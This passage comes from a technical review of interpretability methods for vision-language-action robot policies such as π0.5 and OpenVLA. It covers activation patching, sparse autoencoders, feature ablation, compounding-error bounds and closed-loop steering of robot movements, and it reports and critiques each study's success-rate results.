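| Marker in mug | 20 | 15 | 10 | 16.1 s | 16.4 s |
| Stack the bowls | 15 | 8 | 11 | 71.8 s | 50.0 s |
| Screwdriver in bin | 10 | 5 | 7 | 37.8 s | 20.0 s |
| Mug in bin | 10 | 3 | 8 | 18.9 s | 21.4 s |
| Tape measure in bin | 10 | 3 | 2 | 30.7 s | 20.8 s |
| Tennis ball in bin | 10 | 8 | 7 | 15.3 s | 11.5 s |
| All tasks (times: average of the seven medians) | 100 | 64 | 67 | 34.9 s | 26.5 s |

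The difference between 64 and 67 successes could easily be due to chance, though 100 trials per policy could also miss a real difference of several points. The difference in time is less likely to be chance. The average of the seven medians is 24% lower for the restricted policy, and shuffling the policy labels within each task produced a difference this large only about 1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant on any single task. Stacking bowls and moving the screwdriver account for about two thirds of the gap, and the restricted policy was slightly slower on two tasks. Only successful trials count toward the medians, so the two policies' times come from different sets of trials. For the mug, one median is based on three successes and the other on eight.

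A first-step test could not have revealed this difference. E describes where the first action chunk is heading, but a policy can head for the right object and still take 20 seconds longer because it fumbles the grasp. Whether it fumbles, and how quickly it recovers, depends on states that arise later. The restriction reduces the estimated computation of π0.5 by only 5%, so faster computation probably does not explain the difference. Swann and colleagues suggest that layers 14 to 16 may be less prone to overfitting, but they did not test this.

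### What retraining does to the inference

Swann and colleagues acknowledge that their patches cover only the start of an episode, when both objects are in view, but argue that the closed-loop results partly make up for this. They reason that if grasping and placing relied on very different connections from the first reach, removing those connections should have lowered the success rate.

This does not follow, because they trained or fine-tuned every restricted policy with the connections already missing, rather than cutting them in a finished policy and running it unchanged. For MolmoBot, one procedure repeated the full training of 200,000 steps followed by another 50,000, and the other trained the released policy for 50,000 more steps. For π0.5, they fine-tuned both versions from the same starting model on the same robot data. Even if the released MolmoBot relies on layer 10 when it closes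 the gripper, a version trained without that connection could learn to get the same information from layer 24, and the success rate would not drop.

Robot policies can recover from much larger removals. In *Drop-Then-Recovery*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) deleted whole layers from the language part of the backbone and then fine-tuned what was left. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the full π0.5 succeeded 91.7% of the time. Using several rules, the researchers selected nine of the 18 layers to delete in eight different ways. After fine-tuning, all eight policies succeeded between 88.0% and 94.2% of the time. When they deleted 16 layers, the range widened to 81.9% to 92.2%, so the choice of layers matters more when fewer remain. Sun and colleagues distinguish a layer's importance, the immediate loss when it is removed, from its recoverability, how well the policy performs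 after fine-tuning. They note that a policy can recover easily from losing an important layer.

The restricted policies of Swann and colleagues show that layers 23 to 25 can supply enough information for whole tasks, including grasping and placing, once the network has learned to depend on them. The patching map led the researchers to this result, which is useful to anyone who wants a faster robot. The result does not show which connections the unrestricted policy uses after its first movements.

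As a control for the choice of layer, the study includes a policy that keeps only layer 12. This policy was trained for only 50,000 steps, so it should be compared with the layer-24 policy given the same shorter training, which scored 44.5%, rather than with a fully trained one. The comparison can help show whether any layer would do after retraining, but not what the released policy did with layer 12, because both policies were retrained.

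The original patches also never ran in a closed loop. Suppose a patch at the first timestep sends the arm towards the banana, with E = 0.8. Half a second later, the policy receives new images, and the instruction still specifies the apple. E is 0.8 whether the arm then turns back or carries on because the gripper is now closer to the banana.

Keeping the patch in place raises a different problem. The donor activations come from a scene with the arm at its starting position, but after the first chunk the arm in the edited run has moved. Swann and colleagues point out that clean pairs of inputs exist only at the start.

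### Blocking connections without retraining

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) came closer to the missing test in *VLA-Trace*. They blocked some of the routes by which one set of positions influences another and kept the block in place throughout each simulated task, without retraining the policy. Each success rate for blocks across all layers comes from 200 episodes. The following results are for π0.5 on LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tasks.

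| What the researchers blocked, in all layers | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.5% |
| The action expert's access to image positions | 0.0% |
| The action expert's access to text positions | 39.0% |
| Exchange between image and text positions in the backbone | 0.0% |
| That exchange, and the action expert's access to text positions | 71.5% |

Blocking access to the image positions layer by layer reduced success to 4% at the most vulnerable layer. This result comes from whole runs without retraining, and it is evidence that π0.5 depends on a narrow range of layers. It also agrees with the patching result that π0.5 holds the target's location at image positions.

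The last two rows show why a failure under a block needs careful interpretation. Stopping the exchange between images and text reduced success from 93.5% to zero, which suggests that the policy has to combine them. But when Shi and colleagues also hid the text from the action expert, success rose to 71.5%. If the task had failed for lack of combined information, hiding the text too should not have helped. One explanation is that text activations computed without the images are unlike anything the action expert received in training, and did more harm than no text. The second block raised success only on LIBERO-10. On the other three sets of tasks, success stayed about the same or fell.

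Patching avoids some of this difficulty because the replacement activations come from a normal run on a similar scene, but blocking is easier to sustain because it doesn't need a matching donor at every step. Neither study combined these advantages by running π0.5 without retraining and using a sequence of matched activations to redirect it to a different object.

### Scoring image regions by the change in action

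Another approach is to test a single step and check whether the results predict success across tasks. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, ICML 2026) developed the Interventional Significance Score for this purpose. The method edits the policy's input images rather than its activations.

For each recorded image, the researchers generate 100 random masks on a coarse grid. Each mask leaves about 30% of the image sharp and blurs the rest. They run the policy on every masked image and compute the squared difference between the new action and the original one. A region's score is the average of these differences over the masks that blur it. Because every mask blurs most of the image, a region with no influence still gets the average score rather than zero, so scores are meaningful only relative to those of other regions. Scoring one set of images takes 5.18 seconds, compared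 with 0.079 seconds for a normal prediction.

Zhang and colleagues kept the states fixed so that errors from diverging runs would not affect the score. To relate the score to success on whole tasks, they took the highest-scoring tenth of the image and calculated the share that lay on walls, reflections, unrelated objects and other things that should not affect the action. They call this share the Nuisance Mass Ratio. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and measured its success on those and on 23 new ones, with 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds.

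The correlation between the ratio and the success rate was −0.77, so the policy tended to fail more often on tasks where it relied more on irrelevant regions. This correlation accounts for about 59% of the variation in success. It is the strongest of five that the researchers calculated, each with a different cut-off for the highest-scoring part of the image. The 205 data points come from only 41 tasks and one fine-tuned model.

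The correlation doesn't show how much the irrelevant regions contribute to failure. Masking has a problem similar to the one with blocked connections. *ActGaze* (2026) notes, about its own related score, that blurring only approximates removing information and can produce images unlike those in training. The policy also averaged 59% success on the tasks it had trained on and 24% on new ones, so part of the correlation may reflect this gap. Yet it never succeeded at three of the training tasks (placing cups, fitting a ring onto a peg and sorting shapes), while it removed a USB stick from a computer 98% of the time without having trained on any similar task. The precision a task demands could affect both the success rate and which parts of the image influence the action. To separate these explanations, a researcher could change only the background within each task and check whether success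 falls most where the ratio is high.

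## Robot features that look intact on recorded data but fail in operation

Swann and colleagues replaced all the activations at a position at once, so their patches could not separate the target's location from whatever else those activations hold. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that separating a layer's contents is hard because a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers. Each number mixes parts of many quantities, and a single quantity, such as the gripper's next action, spreads over several numbers.

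A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of numbers z, called features, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature z_i by a fixed vector d_i and adds up the results, along with a constant vector b, to get a reconstruction:

ĥ = b + Σ_i z_i d_i.

Researchers train both parts on recorded activations to minimize the squared error |h − ĥ|². Some penalize active features to keep the list sparse. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, instead kept only the largest values, an average of 64 per vector. To insert the SAE, they ran the policy up to a chosen layer, replaced h with ĥ, and ran the rest of the network. If the SAE has captured everything the policy uses, the policy should behave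 as before.

The usual measure of an SAE's quality is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − Σ|h − ĥ|² / Σ|h − h̄|²,

where h̄ is the average activation and the sums run over recorded examples. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs the average scores 0. The subtracted ratio is the normalised error.

Explained variance doesn't measure actions, so it is further from behaviour than a single-step test. For example, an activation might consist of two independent numbers with variances of 999 and 1. An SAE that copies the first exactly and replaces the second with its average explains 99.9% of the variance. But if the policy uses only the second number to decide when to close the gripper, the reconstruction removes all the information used for that decision.

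### High variance explained, no successful runs

Jin and colleagues trained SAEs on π0.5 and on OpenVLA, an older VLA with seven billion parameters. They then ran 10 rollouts of each of the 40 LIBERO tasks, replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction at every step.

| Part of the policy | Layer | Variance explained | Success, unedited | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
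| OpenVLA | 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 (last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | 0, 5, 11, 16 | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 0, 5, 11, 17 | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

Task success was 0% with the reconstruction that explained the most variance of any in the table, but 97.2% with the one that explained the least variance for π0.5, at layer 17 of the action expert.

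A different measurement on recorded runs did show that the OpenVLA features had lost some information about whether a rollout succeeded. Jin and colleagues averaged the activations over each rollout and trained a classifier to predict success from them. On one set of ten tasks, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 0.976 with the original activations and 0.794 with the SAE features.

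One possible response is to include actions in the SAE's training. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for an agent that sorts shapes into buckets. Its training objective also rewards features from which a linear layer can predict the policy's action scores. In the two-number example, this would penalise the SAE for dropping the second number. But the activations and action scores still come from saved runs, so the training can't account for states that arise only when the reconstruction is in use.

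### Why the arm stops

Jin and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's failure to the way it outputs actions. The model produces each movement as a sequence of seven numbers, picking each from 256 bins. If two bins have nearly equal scores, a small error in the activations can change which one the model picks. If the bins are adjacent, the movement changes by only about 1/256 of its range. But the bins can also be far apart, and a wrong choice affects the numbers that follow it.

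The wrong movement leads to a new image, and the reconstruction introduces another error there. At some point the policy outputs a movement close to zero. The arm barely moves, so the next image is almost the same and the policy outputs almost the same movement again. The point on the line came to rest at 2d in a similar way.

Jin and colleagues observed the last part of this sequence: failed rollouts typically fell to near-zero actions and stayed there. They inferred the earlier parts without testing them separately. One test would be to run the reconstruction on images from successful rollouts and count how many bins change. If the movements were already near zero on those images, a single-step test would have revealed the failure without any rollouts. If they were almost correct, the loop must have turned small errors into large ones. The results in the table fit both possibilities, because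 variance explained measures neither the error in a single action nor how errors grow in the loop.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence on the bins. With SAEs inserted, OpenVLA's success was 0% at every layer except the last, while OpenVLA-OFT, a later version that outputs continuous numbers, reached 99.2%. Size does not explain the difference, since both versions have seven billion parameters. But the difference may not be due to the bins alone, because OpenVLA-OFT also outputs eight movements at a time and was fine-tuned with a different objective. In a larger test across all 32 layers, OpenVLA-OFT's success averaged 80.1% with SAEs, compared with 95.4% without them.

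Continuous output does not always protect a policy from reconstruction error, either. X-VLA, which generates continuous movements by a process like that of π0.5, fell from 95.2% to 50.6% in the same series of tests. π0.5 fell only from 89.9% to 81.3%, although its average reconstruction error was more than twice as large (0.018, compared with 0.008 for X-VLA). The bins may well contribute to OpenVLA's failure, but some other property of a policy must also affect how much error it tolerates.

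### Averaging across the action chunk

The action expert of π0.5 has 50 positions, one for each movement in its action chunk. Grant and colleagues compared two ways of applying an SAE to them. One reconstructs the activation vector at each position separately. The other reconstructs the average of the 50 vectors and writes the result back to all 50 positions. The second method reduced success from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the normalised error was at most 0.05.

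If the activations at two positions are +1 and −1, their average is 0. An SAE can reconstruct this 0 perfectly, but writing it to both positions removes the difference between them. Grant and colleagues describe the averaged SAE as trained to reconstruct the average, so its low error presumably doesn't account for the information lost in averaging. They suggest that in π0.5 the lost information includes the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

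Averaging was not harmful in every policy. The following figures are success rates, averaged over the layers tested.

| Policy | Unedited | SAE at each position | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (action expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 (action generator) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

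Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations of the last three policies vary little between positions. They also varied the number of active features in π0.5, testing two layers of the action expert. With the SAE applied at each position, 109 of 240 rollouts succeeded with 32 active features and 205 of 240 with 128, which is almost the unedited rate. The averaged SAE still failed in most rollouts, succeeding in 3 of 240 with 32 active features and 10 of 240 with 128.

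The collapse under averaging occurs when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. If researchers keep the original activations and add only the intended change, the network retains the information that averaging removes from the reconstruction. In single comparisons, this method raised the averaged SAE's success from 0% to 73.3% in OpenVLA-OFT and from 2% to 82% in GR00T N1.5. Grant and colleagues report no such result for π0.5.

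### Removing one feature at a time

Jin and colleagues used the same approach to edit individual features. They multiplied the chosen features by a factor α to get a new list z′, decoded both lists, and added the difference to the original activations:

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z).

The constant b and all the unchanged features cancel. For a single feature i, this leaves

h′ = h + (α − 1) z_i d_i.

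Setting α = 0 removes the feature's contribution, α = 1 changes nothing, and α > 1 amplifies it. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in h, so this edit can be used even in OpenVLA, where full reconstruction fails. The size of the edit also depends on z_i, which is zero when the feature is inactive. An edit's strength can therefore change during a rollout as the edited policy reaches new states, even if α is fixed.

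To choose features, the researchers first looked for events in recorded rollouts. They approximated the gripper's path with straight segments and marked the points where the segments met, then grouped similar points across rollouts of the same task. The groups correspond to moments such as grasping or releasing an object. They compared four ways of ranking the features:

- **Event-aligned** ranking looks for a spike, a step up or a step down in a feature's activation within five steps of an event. It subtracts the average over this window, so a constant activation scores zero.
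- **Window-mean** ranking uses the average activation in the same windows.
- **Task-mean** ranking uses the average activation over all steps.
- **Random-alive** selection draws at random from features that are active at least once, leaving out those chosen by the other methods.

They removed the top five features in OpenVLA and the top three in each layer of π0.5, one feature at a time, and kept each edit in place for the whole rollout. The table gives average success rates.

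| Part of the policy | Layer | Unedited | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random-alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone | 0, 5, 11, 16 | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.7–96.7% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert | 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 action expert | 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
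| π0.5 action expert | 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| π0.5 action expert | 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, the event-aligned features mattered most, and the top three accounted for nearly all the loss. The event-aligned ranking shared only 5% of its choices with the other two scores, so the timing of a feature's activity seems to provide information beyond its average level.

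π0.5 still depends on its backbone, despite the small effects there. When the researchers removed 16 random active features at once at layer 0, success on one set of tasks fell from 97.8% to 8.0%. The same removal at layer 16 had almost no effect, probably because an edit that late reaches few of the connections to the action expert.

### What the collapse of the action expert shows

Removing features that align with events stops π0.5, but this doesn't show that the features control those events. Removing window-mean or task-mean features caused the same collapse, and task-mean ranking doesn't use events. Because success fell to zero, the experiment can't distinguish a feature needed only for grasping from one that every movement depends on. Jin and colleagues interpret the result as broad sensitivity, without evidence that each feature has a specific role.

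They tested this with a weaker edit (α = 0.7) at layer 11. They chose features from events in one task, then suppressed them in that task and in a different one. Success fell by 24.0 percentage points in the original task and 26.9 in the other. In OpenVLA, removing the features completely lowered success by 17.8 and 17.3 points, respectively. Many of these features therefore seem to be involved in movements the tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

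The random-alive features show that π0.5 can still work after many features are removed one at a time. They are an imperfect control, though, because removing a strongly active feature changes the activations more than removing a weakly active one, and window-mean and task-mean rankings select strongly active features by design. Removing the scored features could do more damage only because the edits are larger.

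To control for the size of the edit, the researchers set the top event-aligned feature at layer 17 to 0.6 of its activation and measured the length of the resulting push at every step. They then applied pushes of the same length in directions found without an SAE. Over 200 rollouts per condition, the unedited policy succeeded 99.0% of the time, and the SAE edit reduced this to 77.0%. Success was 79.5% with a direction along which the activations vary strongly, 89.0% with a random direction, and between 83.0% and 90.5% with three others. The random push therefore lowered success by 10 points, nearly half of the 22 lost with the SAE feature. The "random" direction was the highest-scoring of 64, so an arbitrary one might lower success less.

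In OpenVLA, none of the size-matched edits had a detectable effect, and neither did setting the SAE feature to 0.6. The 19-point loss from removing features completely therefore has no control edit of the same size.

How long an edit stays in place also matters. Jin and colleagues ran π0.5 from 180 starting states where it had succeeded unedited, and removed one event-aligned feature at layer 17 for different periods. Success was 16.7% when they removed it throughout the rollout and 71.1% when they removed it only for the 30 steps before the expected finish. Removing it for an earlier 30 steps gave 58.3%, but they had picked the period when the feature was most active, so those edits may have been larger. Removing a random feature for the final 30 steps gave 91.7%. A longer edit covers more of the moments when the feature is needed and also gives the states more time to diverge, and these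 runs don't separate the two effects.

### Movements that success rates leave out

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on a real robot arm and asked it to approach either red or yellow chips. They measured the distance between the gripper and the chips named in the instruction. As they suppressed features more strongly at layer 17 of the action expert, the gripper ended up farther from those chips, a gradual change that a yes-or-no score would not show. The effects in earlier layers were noisier. They kept the edit strength α within a narrow range because strong edits could cause large, unsafe movements. They did not reliably control which colour the arm approached.

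In simulated tasks, editing features changed the robot's movements even when every run succeeded. Amplifying one feature by 1.5 raised a bowl 6.1 cm higher than usual, and all 30 trials succeeded. A different feature on another task added 7.2 cm, and all 20 trials succeeded. In OpenVLA, among pairs of edited and unedited runs that both succeeded, removing event-aligned features moved the gripper's path by an average of 4.47 cm, compared with 1.84 cm for random features.

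These edits adjusted a movement the robot was already making. Amplifying one feature had raised a bowl slightly when the instruction was to move it. In a later experiment, the researchers replaced that instruction with an unrelated one, and amplifying the same feature no longer raised the bowl.

### Choosing which features to run

Testing every feature in a closed loop would take a lot of computation. At layer 31 of OpenVLA, about 2,600 features are active at least once in each of the four sets of LIBERO tasks. Testing them all at five rollouts per task would take about 520,000 rollouts for this one layer, more than the roughly 420,000 that Grant and colleagues ran for their whole study of six policies. Testing only the top five event-aligned features in each set took 1,000 rollouts.

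Jin and colleagues therefore choose candidates using scores that are easy to compute from recorded runs, then test the candidates in closed-loop rollouts. But a shortlist can leave out useful features. The feature that raised the bowl by 6.1 cm came from the random sample. The event-aligned score also can't detect a response to an object slipping from the gripper if the gripper's path stays the same.

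## Constant edits that the control loop amplifies or cancels

When the reconstruction stopped OpenVLA's arm, the results could not show whether the first movements were already wrong or the control loop had enlarged small errors. Researchers in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations, have long studied how much a loop can enlarge an error. Their answers also apply to edits if we treat the unedited policy as the demonstrator and the edited policy as the imitator.

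### Bounds on compounding error

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound for runs of T steps in which each step has a cost between 0 and 1. If the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's with average probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits, the imitator's expected total cost is at most T²ε higher than the demonstrator's.

The proof depends only on the first wrong action, before which both runs pass through the same states. Let ε_t be the probability of a wrong action at step t in the demonstrator's states. The first wrong action comes at step t with probability at most ε_t, and it adds at most T to the cost from then on. The ε_t sum to Tε, so the total extra cost is at most T²ε.

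For an edit, ε can be measured in a fixed-history test as the share of recorded steps at which the edit changes the action. If an edit changes one action in a thousand, it can add at most 2.5 to the cost of a 50-step run, out of a possible 50. In a 500-step run the limit is 250 out of 500. The bound is loose because it is derived without any assumption about recovery, so it covers the case where one wrong action ruins every later step.

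Counting wrong actions doesn't help much with a robot whose movements vary continuously. An edit that shifts every movement by a tenth of a millimetre changes every action, so ε is 1 and the bound is T², which exceeds the maximum possible loss for a run. The edit's effect depends instead on the size of each error and whether it grows.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning When Actions Are Continuous*, proved that in some control problems, any smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from demonstrations makes larger errors in operation than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even if the environment damps disturbances by itself and the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic. Demonstrations that stay close to one path contain little information about how to respond away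 from it, so an imitator can match the recorded actions closely and still push deviations outwards, as the policy on the line did with k = −0.1. This is a worst-case result, and the proof excludes policies with memory, policies whose actions jump or vary randomly in a way that depends strongly on the state, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states.

### Measured growth of a single error

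One theoretical argument for action chunking assumes that the environment shrinks every deviation by the same factor at each step, so an error fades while the robot carries out the chunk. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this assumption by measuring what happens to small errors in twelve simulated manipulation tasks.

At each chosen state, Goyal added a random error to one movement of the arm, with a typical size equal to the policy's prediction error on demonstrations outside its training data. The run then continued under replay, where the robot carried out the remaining recorded movements unchanged, or under replanning, where the policy chose a new movement at every step. The comparison run for replanning used the same policy and random draws, without the added error.

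In replay, which Goyal calls "open-loop", the later actions stay fixed but the states can change, so it isn't a fixed-history test. Replay therefore measures the direct effect, in Mahale's sense, of one changed action, while replanning measures the total effect.

If a deviation changes by a constant factor at each step, its logarithm follows a straight line:

log(distance after j steps) ≈ c + λj.

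The error grows when the slope λ is positive and decays when it is negative. Goyal fitted the slope over 24 steps and averaged it over several random errors. Goyal classified a state as growing or shrinking only if the average slope was at least 2.365 standard errors from zero and large enough to double or halve the error over the window (|λ| ≥ ln 2/24, or 0.029). All other states were classified as unresolved. The table gives results under replay from states in the demonstrations. The last column uses only the first eight steps, and its threshold is a doubling over those steps.

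| Task | Median λ | Shrinking | Unresolved | Growing | Growing, first 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object | 0.015 | 0.0% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Move a can | 0.009 | 2.9% | 82.0% | 15.1% | 60.6% |
| Hang up a tool | 0.026 | 1.4% | 67.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% |
| Make coffee | 0.007 | 5.5% | 76.1% | 18.4% | 42.0% |
| Open a cabinet | 0.016 | 1.2% | 95.6% | 3.2% | 74.4% |
| Turn on a tap | 0.023 | 1.0% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 84.5% |

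Growing states outnumber shrinking ones in every row, but most states are neither. This is plausible for an arm in free space because, if its commands are relative movements, an arm that starts slightly to one side and repeats the same commands stays offset by the same amount.

Growth rates differ more between states within one task than between tasks. The median rate gives growth by a factor of 1.9 over 24 steps for hanging up a tool, which requires a precise insertion, and 1.2 for moving a can. But the tool-hanging states range from shrinking by almost half at the 5th percentile to growing about fifteenfold at the 95th, so a single rate for the task would describe few of them.

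The last column shows that a state's rate also depends on the length of the window used to measure it. The two runs usually separate quickly in the first few steps and then stay about the same distance apart. A short window covers only the early separation, while a long one averages it with the later steps, when the distance barely changes. A reported share of "unstable" states therefore means little without the window length.

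Under replanning, the error counted as shrinking in only 3 to 88 states per task. Replanning often stopped the growth of errors that grew under replay, but it almost never made them shrink. The threshold misses slow corrections, though. A policy that removes 2% of a deviation at each step would count as unresolved, but it would remove nearly two thirds of it in 50 steps.

Goyal also trained a network to predict the growth rate from camera images and the arm's readings of its own position. For lifting an object, the rank correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.76 under replay and 0.82 under replanning. For hanging up a tool, it was 0.63 and 0.24. With only recorded states, a researcher could therefore make a fair guess at where an error will grow in the easier lifting task, but not at how the deployed policy will affect it in the harder tool-hanging task. These rates also describe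 one error at one step, whereas a constant edit adds a new error at every step. Goyal notes that the experiments do not show how repeated errors combine.

### Neurons held at a fixed value

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, kept their edits in place at every step. Their method uses a part of each network layer whose output is a weighted sum, Σ_i a_i w_i, where the vectors w_i are fixed and the weights a_i (the activations of individual neurons) depend on the input. Passing w_i through the model's output matrix gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. They selected neurons whose highest-scoring words shared a meaning, such as "slow" or "up", and set the activation a_i of each selected neuron to the same number α regardless of the input.

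The setting is constant, but the edit isn't. It changes the layer's output by

Σ_i (α − a_i) w_i,

summed over the selected neurons. With α = 10, a neuron whose normal activation is 1 contributes a change of 9w, and one whose normal activation is 6 contributes 4w. As with the scaled SAE features, the push therefore changes during a run.

In simulation, Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA on the ten longer LIBERO tasks, with ten rollouts per task for each combination of steering strength and number of neurons. Steering "fast" neurons moved the gripper 28% further on average than steering "slow" neurons. This figure compares two edits, so it doesn't measure how much either changed the gripper's movement from that of the unedited policy. Steering "up" neurons gave an average displacement of 0.098 when the neurons came from all layers, 0.086 when they came from the later half and 0.007 when they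 came from the earlier half.

They also steered π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5 that outputs its movements as tokens, on a real arm. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without labelling the variation. For height, they ran each edited policy ten times and recorded how high the gripper rose. The "low" edit gave the lowest paths, while the "high" edit gave paths similar to the unedited policy's. For speed, they computed both the edited and the unedited movement at every step but carried out only the unedited one. The "slow" edit produced the smallest movements, and the "fast" edit again made little difference.

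The paper presents the two experiments together, but the height experiment is a sustained closed-loop test and the speed experiment is a fixed-history test. The speed experiment shows that the "slow" edit shortens the next movement in states that the robot reaches at normal speed. If the robot actually moved more slowly, its observations would show it falling behind the usual course of the task, and the policy might respond with longer movements or get stuck. Häon and colleagues mention that their groups of neurons can fail to distinguish "slow and stuck" from "slow and careful", and they do not report how often the steered robots completed their tasks.

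### Strength adjusted by feedback

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, did measure task success. Their method, CTRL-STEER, replaces the constant α with one that changes during the run. Let c_t be the height or speed of the gripper at step t, let c* be the target, and let e_t = c* − c_t be the error. The strength is then

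α_t = K_P e_t + K_I (e_0 + e_1 + … + e_t) + K_D (e_t − e_(t−1)).

This is a PID controller, standard in engineering, whose three terms respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. Babu and colleagues set the constants K_P, K_I and K_D to 4, 0.5 and 1, kept α_t between 0 and 20, and applied the same strength to ten neurons. The target was either twice the gripper's initial height or a speed of 30 cm/s.

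They trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, separately for each task. It takes as input the activations of the selected neurons, the latest change in those activations, its own previous output and the time. It then sets a separate strength for each neuron. Its reward combines height or speed with success at the task.

The following figures are for OpenVLA, averaged with equal weight over the four sets of LIBERO tasks from the published results for each set.

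| Strength | Success, height steering | Average height | Success, speed steering | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed, α = 5 | 70.8% | 0.79 m | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Fixed, α = 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 m | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed, α = 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.79 m | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

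Babu and colleagues conclude that feedback steers the robot while preserving success, but on these tasks the controllers seem to have preserved success mainly by changing little. Average height and speed stayed where they were without steering, and speed never came near the target of 30 cm/s. Success was higher than with α = 20, but for height, fixed steering at α = 10 preserved it just as well.

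The researchers prefer other measures to average height, because an arm that has to reach down to the table has a low average however it moves in between. One is the area of the height curve above a threshold. Under the PID controller, this area rose by 1% to 2% in each set of tasks, far less than it varied between runs. The area also adds up over time, so a failed run that continues to the time limit can score highly. This may explain why fixed steering nearly quadrupled the area with X-VLA even though the average height fell.

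The choice of neurons may explain why strong steering failed to raise the arm. Babu and colleagues searched for neurons using the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", and the PID controller raises or lowers all ten neurons together. This kind of controller works only if stronger steering reliably raises the arm higher. If it doesn't, the error persists and the accumulated term keeps growing. For example, with a constant error of 1 metre, the formula takes 32 steps to reach the maximum of 20, the setting at which fixed steering fails.

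Results on a different set of simulated pick-and-place tasks were more favourable. Fixed steering at α = 20 raised the average speed from 16.9 to 25.2 but cut success from 40% to 14.9%. The PID controller achieved about a quarter of that speed increase (to 18.9) and the learned controller about half (to 21.4). Neither reduced success, which was 45.8% with the PID controller and 48.9% with the learned one.

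Babu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of feedback with a robot that puts a mug in a microwave. Strong fixed steering lifts the mug into the top of the microwave, while the learned controller reduces the steering strength during insertion. The PID formula would tend to increase the strength at that point, because the arm moves further from the target height as it comes down to insert the mug.

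### Edits computed from the current activations

A controller can also take its feedback from inside the network. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a linear "observer" that estimates a quantity from the average activation x at a layer, as q = W·x + b. The quantity might be the height to which the robot will lift an object, or which of two grasps it will use. If q falls below the desired range, whose lower end is q_min, they add

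u = (q_min − q) W/|W|²

to the activations. Since W·u = q_min − q, this moves the estimate exactly to the edge of the range, and no shorter vector would do so. The same formula with the upper end applies when q is too high. If q is already in range, the edit is zero.

They first perturbed the activations of two related policies, π0 and π0-FAST, along W and found that the next movement changed gradually with the size of the perturbation. They then tested the controller in complete runs with π0.5. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot made the preferred choice. The wine-bottle results come from 100 simulated runs per method, and the others from 50 runs on a real robot. The fixed-neurons column uses the method of Häon and colleagues.

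| Preferred choice | Unedited | Changed instruction | Fixed neurons | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The edit guarantees that the observer's estimate is in range at every step, yet the robot used the wrong grasp in about a quarter of the runs with the bottle and the mug. An estimate that predicts behaviour in unedited runs can stop predicting it once an edit targets the estimate itself.

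These effects are large for such a small intervention, but they can't all be due to the adjustable strength. The two methods in the last columns push in different directions and also set the size of the push differently, and only the observer was trained on labelled runs. Testing a fixed push along W in the same tasks would show how much the adjustment contributes.

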